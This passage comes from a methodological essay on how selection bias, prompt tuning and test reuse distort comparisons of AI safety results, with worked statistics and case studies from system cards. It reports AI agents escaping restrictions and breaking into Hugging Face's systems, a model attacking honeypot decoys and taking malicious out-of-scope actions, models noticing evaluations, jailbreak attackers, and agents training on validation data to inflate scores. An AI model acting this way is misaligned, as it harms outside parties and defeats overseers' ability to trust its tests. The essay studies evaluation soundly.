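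The comparison uses separate runs, so it doesn't reuse the labels used to select the prompts. The filter can still violate the equal-probability condition, depending on which discordant pairs it removes. If the old configuration is always safe on a prompt, a discordant pair can only be a new failure, which counts towards c. If it is always unsafe, a discordant pair can only be a fix, which counts towards b. The test remains valid if the filter removes the same share of new failures as of fixes.

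Kübler and colleagues checked how many discordant questions the filter kept for two compressed models. It kept 1,662 of 1,864 (89%) for the version with an 8-bit attention cache and 2,116 of 2,472 (86%) for the one with 4-bit weights. These totals do not show whether the filter favours one side. If the 8-bit version were as accurate as the original and the 202 lost questions split 121 to 81, the remaining counts would differ by 40, or about one standard error. If all 202 had come from one side, z would be about 5.

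The risk is greater in safety testing, where the old configuration usually handles most prompts safely. In Cacioli's ten runs on general knowledge questions, Llama 3 was always wrong on 906 of them and always right on 524, so this filter would remove many questions of both kinds. A safety set is likely to be far more lopsided. Suppose that in ten trial runs on 2,000 prompts, the old configuration is always safe on 1,800, always unsafe on 20, and mixed on 180. The comparison run might then give:

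| Old configuration in ten trial runs | Prompts | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1,800 | 0 | 27 |
| Always unsafe | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Mixed | 180 | 40 | 20 |
| **All prompts** | **2,000** | **47** | **47** |

On the full set, the unsafe rate has not changed, with 47 new failures and 47 fixes. The filter keeps only the 180 mixed prompts, which removes 27 of the new failures but only 7 of the fixes. The remaining 20 new failures and 40 fixes give a p-value of about 0.01 in favour of the new configuration.

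The filter is probably a reasonable way to run fewer prompts when screening many compressed copies of one model, its original purpose, because compression mostly affects questions the model already answered with low confidence. But a new system prompt or a newly trained model can cause failures on prompts that the old configuration always handled safely, and those are the regressions a safety team most needs to find.

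### The case for testing on hard prompts

A safety team might object that easy prompts are irrelevant because the team already knows the model refuses them, and the harm comes from the prompts that get through. Testing on known failures also needs far fewer prompts. In an example from the FDA guidance, an existing drug helps 80% of patients and a new one helps 90%. A trial with 90% power would need about 600 unselected patients. It would need fewer than 40 if it enrolled only patients whom the existing drug had failed to help, provided that the new drug helped half of them and few responded to the old one on a second attempt.

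This is a good argument for running such tests. If the team runs both configurations afresh on the prompts that the old one failed, it can soundly claim that the new configuration is unsafe less often on prompts of that kind. This is true in the role-play example, and the rates of 34% and 16% describe that population correctly. The captopril trial in the FDA guidance supported a similar claim, which was valuable for patients with few other options. The trial's patients had severe high blood pressure despite taking a combination of three drugs, and researchers randomly assigned them to captopril or to the same combination again. After eight weeks, blood pressure was normal in 33% of the captopril group and 13% of the other group.

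When the test prompts are those that one configuration failed, a better result for the new configuration does not show that it is better overall. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) warns that a trial with many patients who have already failed on the control treatment is biased in favour of the new one. The guidance accepts a finding of superiority for the patients studied, but not for previously untreated patients in general.

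The overall difference is the average of the differences on the selected and discarded prompts, weighted by their shares of the pool. In the role-play example, the new configuration is 18 points better on the selected quarter of the pool and 6 points worse on the discarded three quarters (28% against 22%), so the two cancel because 0.25 × 18 = 0.75 × 6. When failures are rare, a much smaller deterioration can cancel the improvement. If the old unsafe rate is 1% and the new configuration is 50 points better on the prompts the old one failed, a rise of about half a point on the other 99% is enough. A test on the old failures cannot detect that rise at any sample size, so the team also needs results from the discarded prompts or from a fresh sample.

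Even the narrower claim that the new configuration is safer on hard prompts would be misleading, because "hard" here means hard for the old configuration. The direct requests were just as hard for the new one, and most of them never entered the set. The team could instead define difficulty in a way that favours neither configuration, such as by the seriousness of the harm a prompt could lead to. It could also collect prompts that several other models failed, provided those models are not closely related to either configuration. This condition matters because Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that filtering a test set against one model especially lowers the scores of models built from the same base.

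## Test sets built from an earlier model's failures

Developers often need harder test sets because models have become too good at the old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduces new safeguard tests because the older ones were nearing saturation, where scores are so high that they barely distinguish models. An earlier model's failures are an obvious source of harder prompts, but a large experiment from 2021 shows how using them can distort comparisons. More recent safety results fit the same pattern but have other possible explanations.

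### Filtering four datasets against 18 models

Phang and colleagues worked with 18 language models and four English datasets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on common-sense reasoning. They used each model in turn as the "adversary". An algorithm called AFLite trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that most classifiers got right, and repeated this until few questions qualified for removal. Phang and colleagues then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

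Stronger adversaries generally left harder test sets. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest adversaries, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the scores were so close after filtering that a few questions could move a model several places.

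When the adversary and the tested model shared the same pretrained base, the tested model fell in the rankings in almost every case, usually by several places, and never rose. Noise cannot explain this pattern. The bias appeared even though Phang and colleagues had trained the tested copy separately from the copy used for filtering. On a set built from an old model's failures, a new model with a different base would therefore have an advantage over the old model's close relatives, but that advantage would be weak evidence of its general quality.

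Sets written by people showed signs of the same problem. For the ANLI dataset, crowdworkers wrote questions meant to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored markedly below chance on the questions from those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because they could study only two target models.

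In the two sentence datasets, where five people had labelled each question, filtering with stronger adversaries also left more of the questions on which the labellers disagreed. A safety set could have the same problem. If a judge wrongly labels a borderline response unsafe, the prompt enters the set, and the comparison then depends more on prompts where the judge is least reliable.

The experiment does not show how large the bias would be in a comparison of today's chat models. Its largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, most of its models could not generate text as a chatbot does, and it measured accuracy rather than safety.

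### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of language models, including Cacioli's comparison of two Llama versions and Zhang and Long's reanalysis of agent skills, have found related effects in accuracy. For safety prompts, examples of the practice are easier to find than measurements of its effect on rankings.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes one such benchmark. Its algorithm searches for questions that draw biased answers from a target model, aiming for 50 per model on each of three sensitive attributes. Many of the unused questions were good but happened not to elicit bias from the target. Because the benchmark includes a similar number of questions from each target model's search, it should be reasonably fair between the targets. A model outside that group would probably look less biased relative to the targets than it really is.

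A test set can also be built from prompts that models refused. For *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 3,350 harmful medical requests in Japanese and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models refused, to make sure that the requests deserved a refusal. However, this rule drops requests that nearly every model answered, which may include some of the most dangerous safety gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped filter the requests and were later evaluated on the benchmark. Any advantage this gave them is probably small, because a request needed only two refusals from the five models and the final test embedded the requests in longer conversations.

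*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) provides the clearest recent measurement of a selection effect in safety data, though in a slightly different situation. It tests a model on a social bias benchmark before and after safety training. The model can give a stereotyped answer, give a counter-stereotyped one or abstain. A common score is the share of answers, excluding abstentions, that are stereotyped. This share rose after safety training, although the number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535.

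The share rose because safety training had changed which questions the model answered. A permutation test showed that this change alone could raise the share by 4.7 to 7.0 percentage points, and the observed rise was well within that range (p = 0.87). The result overturned the researchers' earlier claim that safety training had increased the share. The selection here came from the model's abstentions during the test rather than from an earlier model's failures, but it was enough to make a safety measure appear to get worse.

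### Two versions of GPT-5

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default ChatGPT model of August 15, 2025 with the version that replaced it on October 3. OpenAI created two new test sets for the comparison, one on mental health emergencies and one on emotional reliance on the chatbot. It added them to its Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI says it "built around cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses".

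The share of safe responses rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on the mental health set and from 0.507 to 0.976 on the emotional reliance set. In an accompanying post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company also estimates how much the rate of undesired responses fell in real use, and gives a test result for self-harm and suicide:

| Topic | Old unsafe rate in test | New unsafe rate in test | Fall in test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
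|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |

For the first two topics, the apparent improvement is much larger on the tests than in traffic. On mental health, about 10% of the old failures remained in the test but 35% remained in traffic. On emotional reliance, 5% remained in the test and 20% in traffic.

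Chance in the test results cannot explain gaps this large. Each test had more than 1,000 conversations. Even with only 1,000, the mental health rates would give a McNemar's z of at least 23, no matter how many failures the two versions shared.

Selection is a plausible reason for the gaps. OpenAI does not specify which "existing models" supplied the cases, but the August version is an obvious candidate. OpenAI ran the August version on the finished sets rather than reusing old labels, and that version gave safe responses 27% and 51% of the time, not 0%. The sets may still contain too many conversations that the August version handled unusually badly.

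The results for the eleven older categories in the addendum fit this explanation. Their unsafe rates typically fell by about a quarter, and the rate for extremism rose from 6.7% to 7.5%. OpenAI presumably built these sets around the failures of still earlier models, so they were less biased against the August version.

Training could also explain the larger gains on the new sets, because OpenAI trained the October version specifically on these problems. More than 170 clinicians supported the work, some by writing ideal responses, and OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to measure its progress. So a large gain on mental health and emotional reliance would be likely on almost any relevant prompts. Most of the older categories were not a focus of the update, but self-harm was, and the unsafe rates on its two older sets fell by 44% and 47%, about half as much as on the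 new sets. However, OpenAI had worked on self-harm for longer, so fewer easy improvements may have been left.

The test and traffic figures may also measure different things. The addendum counts responses that break OpenAI's policies, while the traffic estimates count responses that do not fully comply with its desired behaviour. If the update removed most serious failures but fewer minor ones, the unsafe rate could fall by 90% and the rate of imperfect responses by 65% in the same conversations. It is unclear how far the two standards differ, because OpenAI's post describes the addendum's test scores as compliance with desired behaviour.

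The traffic estimates are also an imperfect benchmark for judging the tests, because they compare real use of the product over time rather than two models on the same prompts. OpenAI estimates that only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so small detection errors could change the result considerably. The traffic figure for self-harm also reflects additional safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model, so its close match with the test result (65% against 61%) may be partly a coincidence.

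The test and traffic figures could differ even if both were measured perfectly. Suppose half of the August version's undesired responses in traffic came from the kinds of conversation in the mental health set. If those responses fell by 90% and the rest by 40%, the overall fall would be 65%.

On challenging conversations, clinicians found that the October version gave fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an older model: 39% fewer about mental health, 52% fewer about self-harm and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than those in the automated tests, but the two can't be compared directly because the automated tests compared the October version with the August version.

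OpenAI warns that error rates on such sets do not represent average traffic. The warning applies equally to the improvement between versions, even when both models are tested on the same prompts.

### Attack prompts aimed at earlier models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, first published on September 3, 2026, again uses the Production Benchmarks. Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added to the card later that month, did only about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. So a newer model does not necessarily do better on a set of earlier models' failures. The bias should be greatest when the set was built from the failures of one of the two models being compared.

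The card's test of resistance to jailbreaks has a more obvious imbalance. OpenAI instructed automated attackers to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, collected the prompts in a fixed set and ran every model on it. The resulting attack success rates were:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5% | 94.2% | 2.7% | 14.2% |
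| Biology, severe | 87.9% | 89.7% | 1.8% | 18.7% |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% | 78.4% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% | 51.7% | 1.7% | 9.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0% | 41.0% | 8.5% | 20.2% |

OpenAI says it expected the older models to do badly because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat them. Its published 95% confidence intervals do not correct for this, because another sample of similar prompts would also target the older models.

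In *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Astra gets to "move last". The attackers had a chance to look for weaknesses in the older models, but Astra arrived after they had finished. Mowshowitz still accepts that Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table cannot separate this advantage from a real improvement, because the models that did well are the ones that the attackers had not targeted and that received OpenAI's new robustness training. The order of the two older models is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on the high-risk biology prompts, which could mean that it was weaker or that the attackers had concentrated on it.

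As a precaution, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, one that had not produced any of Astra's training data. This helps to show whether Astra had learned to resist attacks in general or only those in the style of its training attackers. The card reports only a combined failure rate for the two halves, but this still limits what the held-out rate could be. Astra's held-out rate is at most twice its overall rate, which would happen if all its failures were on held-out prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's held-out rate is at least twice its overall rate minus 100%, which would happen if it failed on every prompt in the other half.

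| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol on held-out half, at least | GPT-6 Astra on held-out half, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.4% | 5.4% |
| Biology, severe | 79.4% | 3.6% |
| Violence, moderate | 56.8% | 10.6% |
| Violence, severe | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 0% | 17.0% |

In the first three categories, Astra must have done far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the held-out attacker's prompts. Memorising the training attackers' style cannot explain that. In the last two, a large improvement on the held-out half is likely, but the published rates do not guarantee any.

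The comparison is still unfair when an attacker is held out, because that attacker's prompts were also aimed at earlier models. A fairer test would give attackers an equal chance to find weaknesses in each model. OpenAI's multi-turn test comes closer, since its attackers adapt to each model's responses. Astra improved on earlier models on this test too, but Mowshowitz notes that its worst-case results remained far from perfect.

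Developers can easily leave out these qualifications when they repeat the numbers elsewhere. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not mention that the attackers had aimed the prompts at earlier models.

### A test based on an earlier incident

Developers can also select a whole scenario because an earlier model behaved badly in it. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

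OpenAI then built a "honeypot" test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark the agents had been working on. It added a decoy outside the assigned task and measured how often a model attacked the decoy. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports rates of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0% for Astra.

Other OpenAI documents give different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol on versions of this test: 56% in the pre-launch post, 55.4% in the system card and 59.6% on an updated version of the test. Astra's rate is zero in all of them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. Variation of that size cannot explain a difference of about 50 points.

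The choice of scenario probably explains some of the difference. OpenAI already knew that GPT-5.6 Sol could misbehave under these conditions, and it picked tasks that were difficult or impossible, so a high rate of misbehavior for that model was likely even on fresh runs. Astra might have weaknesses in situations that the test does not cover.

Critics focused on another possibility, that OpenAI had trained Astra to avoid this particular kind of failure. The AI publication Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident. Greenblatt thought the drop in specific behaviours from a high rate to almost zero suggested "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI had suppressed individual problems without removing their cause. Greenblatt also noted that OpenAI's plans after the incident appeared to include training models in situations where cheating was tempting.

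Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that Astra's improvements came from general techniques that had been in development long before the incident. Chen said the honeypot was a recent addition and outside the distribution of Astra's reinforcement learning tasks, and admitted that the system card should have explained this better. OpenAI revised the card on September 9 to say that it had not built honeypot training environments to target this test or to reproduce the incident. OpenAI's training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the company presents the honeypot as a test of whether the effects of that training generalise.

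If this account is accurate, OpenAI did not train Astra directly on the test. It does not remove the bias from choosing a scenario in which earlier models had failed. Greenblatt's deeper concern also remains, since a model could learn to avoid cheating only where it expects to be caught. (Greenblatt's overall guess was nevertheless that Astra is more aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.)

Astra often recognises that it is being tested, which makes a rate of zero harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

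A newly designed test found failures that the honeypot had not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated cybersecurity evaluations that resembled recent incidents. Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The published results include no comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. Still, the 12% rate shows that zero failures on one scenario guarantee little about a similar one.

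### A comparison on ordinary tasks

OpenAI also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that it had not chosen because of earlier failures. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It mainly required that it could reconstruct the conversation and files, and that the task had included at least one tool call. Each model produced a new final turn for every task, and an automated monitor flagged misaligned behaviour. Serious flags fell from 73 to 34.

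Together with the tests above and another on workplace restrictions, this gives a range of estimates for the same two models:

| Test | How OpenAI chose the cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Hardest tasks from the benchmark in the incident | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| High-risk biology attacks | Prompts aimed at earlier models | 94.2% | 2.7% | 97% |
| Respecting warnings at work | New scenarios, built after Astra's training | 64% | 19% | 70% |
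| Past Codex tasks | Reconstructable tasks with tool use | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

The falls are largest where OpenAI built the test around earlier models' weaknesses, as expected from selection. But the tests cover different behaviours and use different judges, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The fall on ordinary tasks is probably not a chance result. OpenAI does not publish b and c, but they can be bounded from the totals. If no task drew a serious flag for both models, b would be 73 and c would be 34, with a p-value of about 0.0002. Any overlap would make the p-value smaller. (This assumes that the tasks are independent, which may not hold if many came from the same employees or projects.)

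The monitor is a larger source of uncertainty because it judged behaviour by reading each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the monitor caught 80% of serious misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol but only 37% by Astra, the two models could have misbehaved equally often and still produced 73 and 34 flags. There is no direct evidence that detection rates differed that much. OpenAI found a similar fall in flags, 57%, after excluding tasks on which either model showed signs of suspecting a test, but this check only covers suspicions that the models put into words.

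## Tuning a configuration or an analysis on the test prompts

A team can draw 400 prompts at random, keep all of them, and still report a misleading p-value if it runs several comparisons on those prompts and reports only the one that looked best. The comparisons might use different system prompts, harm categories, judge instructions or numbers of prompts. The p-value from McNemar's test is calculated as if the reported comparison were the only one the team could have reported, so it isn't adjusted for those the team tried and dropped.

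### The best of 20 system prompts

Suppose a team writes 20 system prompts, none of which changes the unsafe rate in the target population. The team runs each one on the same 400 test prompts and compares the results with the old configuration's. If each comparison has 40 discordant pairs, b − c has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √40, which is about 6.3 prompts, or 1.6 percentage points.

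The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal curve lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so

expected gain of the best variant = 1.87 × √40 / 400 = 3.0 percentage points

The best variant would typically fix about 26 prompts and break about 14. If the old unsafe rate was 15%, the new one would appear to be 12% but would return to 15% on fresh prompts. This is regression to the mean again, this time from selecting among system prompts instead of test prompts.

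The chance that at least one of k independent variants passes a one-sided test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^k:

| Variants tried | Expected gain of the best | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 23% |
| 20 | 3.0 points | 64% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 99% |

(With exactly 40 discordant pairs, the test's real false positive rate is 4.0%, which lowers the 64% to 56%.)

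In practice the 20 comparisons are not independent, because they all use the old configuration's labels. If the old configuration was unlucky on these prompts, every variant looks good. When all 21 configurations are equally similar to one another, the difference scores of any two variants have a correlation of 0.5. Variants that differ by only a few words may be more strongly correlated. A correlation of ρ multiplies the expected gain by √(1 − ρ), and it also lowers the chance of a false positive:

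| Correlation between variants | Expected gain of the best of 20 | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 points | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 points | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 14% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the false positive rate is almost three times the advertised 5%.

Usually some variants really are better than others. Suppose their true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point, and the noise is 1.6 points as before, independent for each variant. On average, the best of 20 would appear to be 3.5 points better than the old configuration but really be 1.0 points better. Picking it is still sensible, but the team needs other prompts to find out how good it is.

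*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes the same bias, usually called the winner's curse, in studies that choose among instructions for labelling texts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in automated loops that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the best-scoring version. The experimenters kept 600 items per task out of the loop to see how much of each gain was real. Across nine settings, with selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the real share of the gain was about what a simple model of random noise predicts.

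### Editing step by step

Teams usually tune a system prompt one edit at a time rather than writing 20 prompts in advance and choosing one. They keep an edit if the results improve, then build the next edit on top of it. This can produce a larger false gain than choosing from a fixed list, because edits that improved the results by chance accumulate.

Suppose a team tries 20 edits, none of which makes the model safer in the population. Each edit changes the labels on four of the 400 prompts, with no overlap between edits, and each change is equally likely to be a fix or a new failure. The team keeps an edit only if it fixes more prompts than it breaks, which means a 4–0 or 3–1 split. On average, it keeps about six edits, which together fix 20 prompts and break 5. That looks like an improvement of 3.75 percentage points, with a two-sided exact p-value of 0.004.

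If the team had instead tested each edit separately against the old configuration and picked the best, it could have found at most a 4–0 split, a gain of one point with a p-value of 0.125.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large this effect can be even when the data are pure noise. They simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The simulated analyst looked for attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold in both, then let the 500 strongest vote on each example. The vote was right on over 63% of the held-out examples, but on only about half of a fresh set. A typical chosen attribute had a chance correlation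 of only about 0.015 with the held-out labels, but combining 500 of them was enough to produce the 63% accuracy.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions where entrants submit predicted labels and see only a score. The attacker submits random guesses, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest. With n hidden labels and k submissions, the amount by which the vote's score exceeds 50% grows roughly as √(k/n), even though the vote is built from random guesses. For the best of k guesses fixed in advance, this excess grows only as √(log k / n).

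The difference grows with the number of submissions. With 400 hidden labels and 20 submissions, the best single guess and the vote would both score about 5 points above chance. With 1,000 submissions, the best single guess would score about 8 points above chance and the vote about 31. A system prompt made up of many instructions, each kept because the score went up when it was added, has something in common with that vote, although no honest safety team votes among random guesses.

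### Testing and fixing against a fixed set

Developers do tune configurations on their test prompts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) describes a four-step loop for building applications on language models: define the requirements, test against a fixed "golden set", diagnose the failures, and fix the prompt or another component. Commey recommends a set of 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change.

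The loop is good at catching serious damage. In one of Commey's experiments, which concerned citations rather than safety, adding generic rules to the user prompt cut passes from 26 to 9 out of 30. A paired test would give a p-value below 0.001 no matter which cases passed under each prompt.

If two versions disagree on 10% of 200 cases, a paired test can reliably detect only differences of about 6 percentage points or more. A team that keeps every edit with a measured gain of a point or two will therefore often keep edits whose gain is just noise.

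*SafeTune* (2026) found that four general-purpose models often gave harmful or unhelpful answers to a curated set of prompts. It then introduced an automated search over system prompts and model settings, intended to make responses less harmful while keeping them relevant. Such a search can try far more variants than a person can, so its final score on the prompts that guided it would be weak evidence of safety on other prompts. A fair comparison with the baseline needs prompts that the search never used.

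### Tuning on prompts and training on them

Tuning on test prompts means using the results to choose among configurations, whereas training on them means using the prompts to change the model's weights. A model trained this way may simply learn the right response to each prompt, and the winner's-curse calculation does not limit how much its test score can improve as a result. It could go from 15% unsafe responses to zero on the test set without improving on any other prompts.

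Editing a system prompt after reading individual failures is an intermediate case. The weights stay the same, but the new instructions can closely describe the failed requests. For example, an instruction to refuse questions about a particular chemical may fix one test prompt without changing how the model responds to questions about other chemicals.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI research agents try to build the best model they could for eight machine-learning tasks. When the agents saw only an overall validation score, their results on separate held-out data kept pace with that score, even after up to several hundred attempts. In a second experiment, the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the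 held-out one. The agents had often trained on the validation examples.

The second experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much harm comes from reading the examples alone. The agents had access to the examples and were given aggressive instructions, and for some tasks the validation sets were smaller or had deliberately wrong labels.

Training on prompts that closely resemble the test prompts can also inflate a score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two anonymous answers. They trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts from the same source. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The model may well have improved on Arena-style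 prompts, but the higher win rate doesn't show that it improved in general.

A safety team that trains on paraphrases of its test prompts has the same problem, and holding back some of the paraphrases will not reveal it. The held-out prompts need to come from different templates or sources.

### Evidence that rankings survive reuse

For about a decade, image recognition researchers tuned their models on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If reusing test sets were as harmful as the worst-case theory allows, their research should have gone badly wrong. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

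On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, so the advantage of later models grew. If the old gains had come from overfitting, that advantage should have shrunk, since the designers of later models had had longer to adapt to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

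Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants could see a public score throughout each competition, while a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Roelofs et al. compared the public and final rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One reason may be that competing models resemble each other. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. As with correlated system prompts, a hundred similar models offer fewer chances for a lucky result than a hundred unrelated ones.

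Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. An analyst who uses the test set only to check whether the latest model is clearly better than the previous best learns little about individual examples, so has little to overfit to.

Results are more mixed for automated searches over model settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed several large studies of such searches and found no harm from excessive tuning in about 60% of runs. In the rest, the search settled on a configuration that did worse on data not used in the search than one it had already found.

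### Whether this carries over to small safety sets

The main difficulty is the size of the test set. Mania and colleagues calculate that even under the standard bound, which ignores similarity between models, researchers can evaluate over 257,000 fixed models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and keep every estimate within one percentage point of its true value with 95% probability. With 400 prompts and an unsafe rate of 10%, even a single estimate has only about a 50% chance of being within one point.

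The false gain from choosing the best of 20 independent variants shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. If each variant disagrees with the old configuration on 10% of prompts, the expected gain is:

| Prompts | False gain of the best of 20 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points |
| 50,000 | 0.3 points |

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on estimating overfitting, notes that machine-learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 examples, so there is little concern when a fixed list of models is tested on such a set. Most safety test sets are far smaller.

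The ImageNet models' accuracies also ranged from 21% to 83%, so a false gain of half a point could not reorder many of them. Safety teams often compare two versions of one system that differ by a few points, which is about the size of the false gain on 400 prompts. Even when reusing a test set leaves the ranking unchanged, it can exaggerate individual gains.

There are two smaller reasons for caution. Image researchers mostly worked from overall scores, while safety teams read individual failures. The number of possible answers may also matter. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the worst possible bias is smaller when a problem has many classes than when it has two. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a safety label has two. The comparison is loose, though, because a language model writes a response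 rather than choosing a label.

Safety teams are better off in one respect, because twenty system prompts for the same model probably behave more alike than 66 separately designed image models, which reduces the false gain. Overall, the evidence from image recognition gives good reason to trust large improvements on a reused safety set, but very little reason to trust an improvement of two or three points.

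Chatbot Arena, where systems score close together and noise is large, let some companies test variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4.

To see how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. By the same arithmetic, if a company submitted 27 identical copies with that much noise, the highest score would be a little over 20 points above the average. (The paper's own simulated figures are hard to use. It gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.)

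Real variants differ in quality, so part of a chosen variant's lead may be genuine. Two versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, and that gap probably reflects both quality and luck. The Arena measures user preference, not safety, but the selection effect does not depend on what the score measures.

### Choosing the category, the judge or the settings

A team can tune the analysis without changing the configuration, most simply by choosing which harm category to report. Suppose a test set covers ten categories, with enough prompts in each for the test to have its nominal 5% false positive rate. If the two configurations are equally safe in every category, one-sided tests will find the new one significantly safer in at least one category about 40% of the time. If the report mentions only "a significant improvement on cybercrime", readers can't tell that nine other categories were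 tested.

The wording of the judge's instructions is another choice. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (April 2026), Zhang wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4-6 used each version to judge the same stored responses from six models to 400 HarmBench prompts. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 points. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or style moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. Copyright requests were by far the most sensitive category, with a swing of 39.6 points, while harassment requests had none.

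For a paired comparison, these swings overstate the problem, because stricter instructions usually raise both configurations' rates. The important quantity is how much the difference between two models changes. Zhang's results allow that calculation for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6:

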